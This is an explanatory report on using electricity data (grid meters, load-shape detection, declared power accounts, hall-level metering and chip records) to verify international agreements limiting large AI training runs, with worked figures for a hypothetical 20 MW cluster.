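*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't depend on cooperation. A government would obtain another country's grid data through espionage, or place devices that measure activity on the grid. It would then estimate a facility's number of operations from its energy use, or compare a known site's energy use with what its owner had reported. Economists have used electricity data in a similar way to question China's growth figures. Wasil and colleagues call the method "unproven in practice" for AI and expect it to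 catch only large violations.

They don't discuss contracted or unused capacity. Their method could still detect a run that stays within a contract, because it starts from the energy a site uses. But it would need data on individual sites, since a 20 MW cluster would add only 0.5% to the 4 GW that Dominion's data centers drew at the grid's 2025 peak.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over searching for data centers, partly because one training run can be split across several sites. For known sites, it proposes compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done and an outside inspector, called the verifier, checks parts of it. The operator must show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Unused power affects this method only once the operator has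 chips that could use it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes adding power meters to compute accounting. Both sides would approve the meters' design, and the meters could sit anywhere from the site's main supply to a single chip. The verifier would use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips did, then compare that with the work the operator declared. This calculation doesn't use contracted capacity, so keeping a run within that capacity would not by itself hide it.

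*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a newer method that doesn't rely on a rise in demand. It would put a meter outside the operator's control on the facility's power supply and search the readings for the rhythmic pattern that training produces.

### Four signals from a 20 MW cluster

Suppose a data center has a contract for 100 MW and draws a steady 60 MW. Its owner fills an empty hall with a training cluster that draws a steady 20 MW for 100 days. Metered demand rises by a third, to 80 MW, and stays 20 MW below the contracted maximum. The table shows how the cluster would affect four kinds of evidence.

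| Signal | Effect of the new cluster | Useful within the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for new connections | None | No |
| Annual energy use | Up 9%, from 526 to 574 gigawatt-hours | Slightly, and often too late |
| Interval meter data | Half-hourly readings rise from 60 to 80 MW | Yes |
| Shape of the load from second to second | A regular cycle appears | Yes, with a fast enough meter |

A training cluster that runs on a data center's unused power might still require a technical filing under connection rules like Dominion's. But those rules are vague enough that the absence of a filing is weak evidence about whether a site has added training.

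**Annual energy use.** The cluster uses 48 gigawatt-hours (20 MW × 2,400 hours), which is small compared with what the rest of the site uses in a year. The annual total might also arrive months after the run ends. If the run spanned two reporting years, the increase in each would be smaller still.

Converting the energy into training compute adds more uncertainty, because the result depends heavily on compute utilization and would be zero if the new machines weren't training anything. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much undeclared computing a given power record allows. Kimpson and colleagues say total energy use constrains computing only weakly when an operator is trying to deceive the verifier.

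Half-hourly meter readings would show when a new load started, how large it was and when it stopped. A cluster training around the clock would raise the lowest nighttime readings by as much as the highest daytime readings. That pattern would distinguish it from a service used mainly during the day, but not from other steady computing.

Kimpson and colleagues model a training run in which the GPUs pause about once a second to exchange results, and power falls by about 30% each time. The pace drifts as parts overheat or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency can lose the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a frequency as it gradually changes.

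In simulations where the operator didn't try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings. It wrongly flagged 1% of recordings from sites mainly running inference. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the method detected only a third of the runs, so a utility's half-hourly averages are far too infrequent.

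In the simulations, the main job had the same share of peak power at inference sites as at training sites. The method could therefore help detect when an operator moves existing GPUs from inference to training, even though total demand may change very little.

The 96% figure doesn't apply directly to the example site. In the simulations, the main training run accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, but the new cluster would account for only a quarter of this site's draw. The result also hasn't been tested on a real facility with many GPUs. Some training runs may produce no regular cycle that a meter can detect, so a site without one could still be training.

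### Why demand rises without a training run

A rise in power draw from 60 to 80 MW is weak evidence of training. The hypothetical site described earlier, which filled over three years, had the same rise in its third year because planned servers arrived. A verifier who investigated every such increase would spend most of their time on ordinary growth.

| Cause of the rise | Likely pattern in half-hourly readings | Records that could confirm it |
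|---|---|---|
| Planned servers arrive | A climb or a series of steps over months or years | Delivery schedules and contract history |
| An AI service gains users | A gradual rise, often larger by day | Billing records and traffic data |
| New chips replace old ones | A dip during the work, then a higher level | Purchase records and inventories |
| Hot weather | A rise that follows the temperature and later reverses | Weather data and cooling meters |
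| A new training cluster starts | A step up that lasts day and night | Chip records and readings from the hall |

Ordinary growth would probably cause the most false alarms. Data centers take years to fill, so in a growing market, power demand is rising at many of them at any given time.

Hot weather is easier to rule out. If the example site has a PUE of 1.20, its computers use 50 MW of the 60 MW it draws. If hot weather raised the PUE to 1.30, the site would draw 65 MW. To reach 80 MW without any extra computing, cooling and other overhead would have to raise the PUE to 1.60.

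Inference is the hardest workload to distinguish from training, because it can run on the same GPUs and a new inference cluster might start just as suddenly. If its users live in many time zones, its power demand may also stay fairly level overnight.

The problem is worse when an investigator is searching for unknown sites. About 10,000 H100s draw a continuous 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A utility can see a load of that size, but it can look similar to the load of an aluminum smelter, chip factory, paper mill, large hospital campus or cryptocurrency mine. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country. Millions of ordinary commercial customers have loads similar to the 100 kW that would run about 100 H100s.

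Even when a site is known to be doing heavy computing, power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modeling or financial calculations, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms.

Kimpson and colleagues have since provided simulated rates. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute recording, a site that wasn't doing a large training run would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. So they also tested a rule that combines the evidence from successive recordings. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at such sites. A verifier watching 1,000 real sites for a day might wrongly flag one or two, provided the sites behaved like the simulated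 ones.

At real sites, large batches of inference jobs, and servers that only process users' prompts, can draw power in a repeating cycle similar to that of training. In one test on an A100, the GPU's own power controls produced a regular fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz whenever its workload varied. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of harmless cycles for each facility, but compiling it would require access to the equipment.

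### A declared power account for each site

A verifier could rule out many innocent explanations if each site regularly declared its contracted capacity, the power budget of its installed equipment and its peak draw. The declaration could also list reserve power and the dates when the owner expects more equipment.

Suppose the example site had declared 100 MW of contracted capacity, 66 MW of installed equipment including cooling, and a peak of 60 MW. When the meter reaches 80 MW, the site is drawing 14 MW more than the declared equipment should need. Either the owner has added equipment or the declaration was wrong. If the declaration had mentioned a 20 MW hall due to open that month, the hall would explain the size and timing of the rise, but the verifier would still not know what type of work the site was doing.

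A company that owns both the building and the servers could prepare the account with little effort. In a leased building, the landlord would first have to get the data from its tenants.

The main objection is that the account depends on the operator's honesty. Ansari makes the same criticism of existing AI rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain, which have relied on companies to report their own computing. A utility can confirm the contracted capacity and peak draw, but someone would have to inspect the site to confirm what equipment it holds.

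A declaration could also put unfair pressure on operators that have good reasons to keep capacity unused. They need spare power for equipment failures, hot days and surges in traffic, and they may have promised part of it to customers who haven't moved in yet.

If a regulator treated unused capacity as suspicious, it would have to investigate most of the industry, since Texas data centers together peaked at only half of their approved power. Operators might respond by giving up reserves that keep their services running. An unexplained rise in power use is a better reason for an inquiry than unused capacity. The account could list the purpose of the unused capacity without limiting it.

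### Sharing interval meter data

Utilities already collect interval readings from large customers, so sharing those readings with a verifier would require little new equipment. The verifier could also use past readings to help establish each site's normal power use.

Customers would have reason to object, because the readings could reveal how quickly a company is expanding, when a new cluster starts and when a site has an outage. Anonymous percentages like those UK Power Networks publishes would protect customers, but a verifier couldn't use them to follow up on a particular building.

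As a compromise, the utility could run an agreed test on the full data and report only the sites with unexplained rises. The verifier would learn less about the other sites, but would have to trust the utility to run the test correctly. A national regulator might accept that, but a rival government probably wouldn't trust a utility in the country it was monitoring.

For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest offline meters that both governments have examined. Inspectors would read the logs at the site while the owner supervised, much as nuclear inspectors do. The owner could take apart a random sample of the meters to check that they didn't collect anything else. This would protect the data better than sending it abroad, but it would require regular visits and a secure supply of equipment.

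Load-shape detection would need a separate source of data. The power quality meters that Dominion requires at its biggest electronic loads might be fast enough, but the customer stores the readings, so a verifier who didn't trust the operator would still want an independent meter.

### Metering each hall

A meter on each hall would make a new cluster much easier to locate. In the example, the site's total demand rises by a third, but the new hall goes from almost nothing to 20 MW while the others stay the same, which rules out a general increase in customer traffic. If the hall contains only the training cluster, the rhythm of training would also be easier to see than at the main meter, where other equipment makes up three-quarters of the load.

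The cost of metering depends on how finely the verifier wants to measure power use. Meta's 150 MW cluster would need 60 independent meters for the main switchboards, about 2,300 for the GPU racks, or 83,000 for the chips.

Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters may be enough to measure an entire data center, but the verifier then has to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling, network equipment and other hardware. A meter on each chip avoids most of the error in that estimate but may require changes to the server. Meters on switchboards are a reasonable compromise for identifying a new cluster, though they would give a rougher estimate of its computing. Inspectors would also have to make sure the meters covered every power source, including backup generators.

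Sensors on individual chips could eventually reveal more about what the chips are doing. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a probe on a GPU's power cables distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The probe recorded at 10 megahertz, about a million times faster than the facility meters they expect a verifier to have. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar measurements from an H200 to check whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared. Putting such sensors on every GPU would be far more intrusive than metering a hall.

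### Matching power with chips

Power data becomes more useful when a verifier can compare it with a list of chips. At 2 kW per GB200, a 20 MW rise in power draw should correspond to about 10,000 GPUs. If delivery records show 10,000 new GPUs in the hall, the verifier knows what is drawing the power but still has to find out what the GPUs were used for.

Over 100 days, 10,000 GPUs provide 24 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator can account for 20 million of them with inference jobs that the verifier has checked. The remaining 4 million, a sixth of the total, are enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training at the utilization assumed earlier. The site could therefore have exceeded a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP per training run, but not a limit of 10²⁶.

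Cloud companies already keep much of the information needed to detect training runs. Ansari lists chip-hours, types of chips, network layouts and power draw among the data they collect for billing and operations. Each company's records cover only its own customers, and they don't include organizations that run their own chips.

Compute accounting can also produce false alarms. To avoid missing undeclared work, a verifier would assume that the chips ran efficiently. If the verifier assumes 40% compute utilization and an operator that declared all its work achieves only 30%, a quarter of the estimated computing would appear to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on what operators can achieve in practice and helping less efficient ones improve. They also warn that external sensors will always leave some margin of error, so the method suits rules that can tolerate a small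 amount of undeclared computing.

Other checks could narrow that margin. The verifier could rerun samples of the declared work on secure computers, which would have to keep the operator's models and data from leaking. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments granted them access, but expect most of the more technical methods to need years of development.

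Power data could help fill gaps in chip records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest but might still miss around a million. A site that suddenly draws another 20 MW, with no new chips on record and no other explanation in its account, would be a good place to send inspectors.
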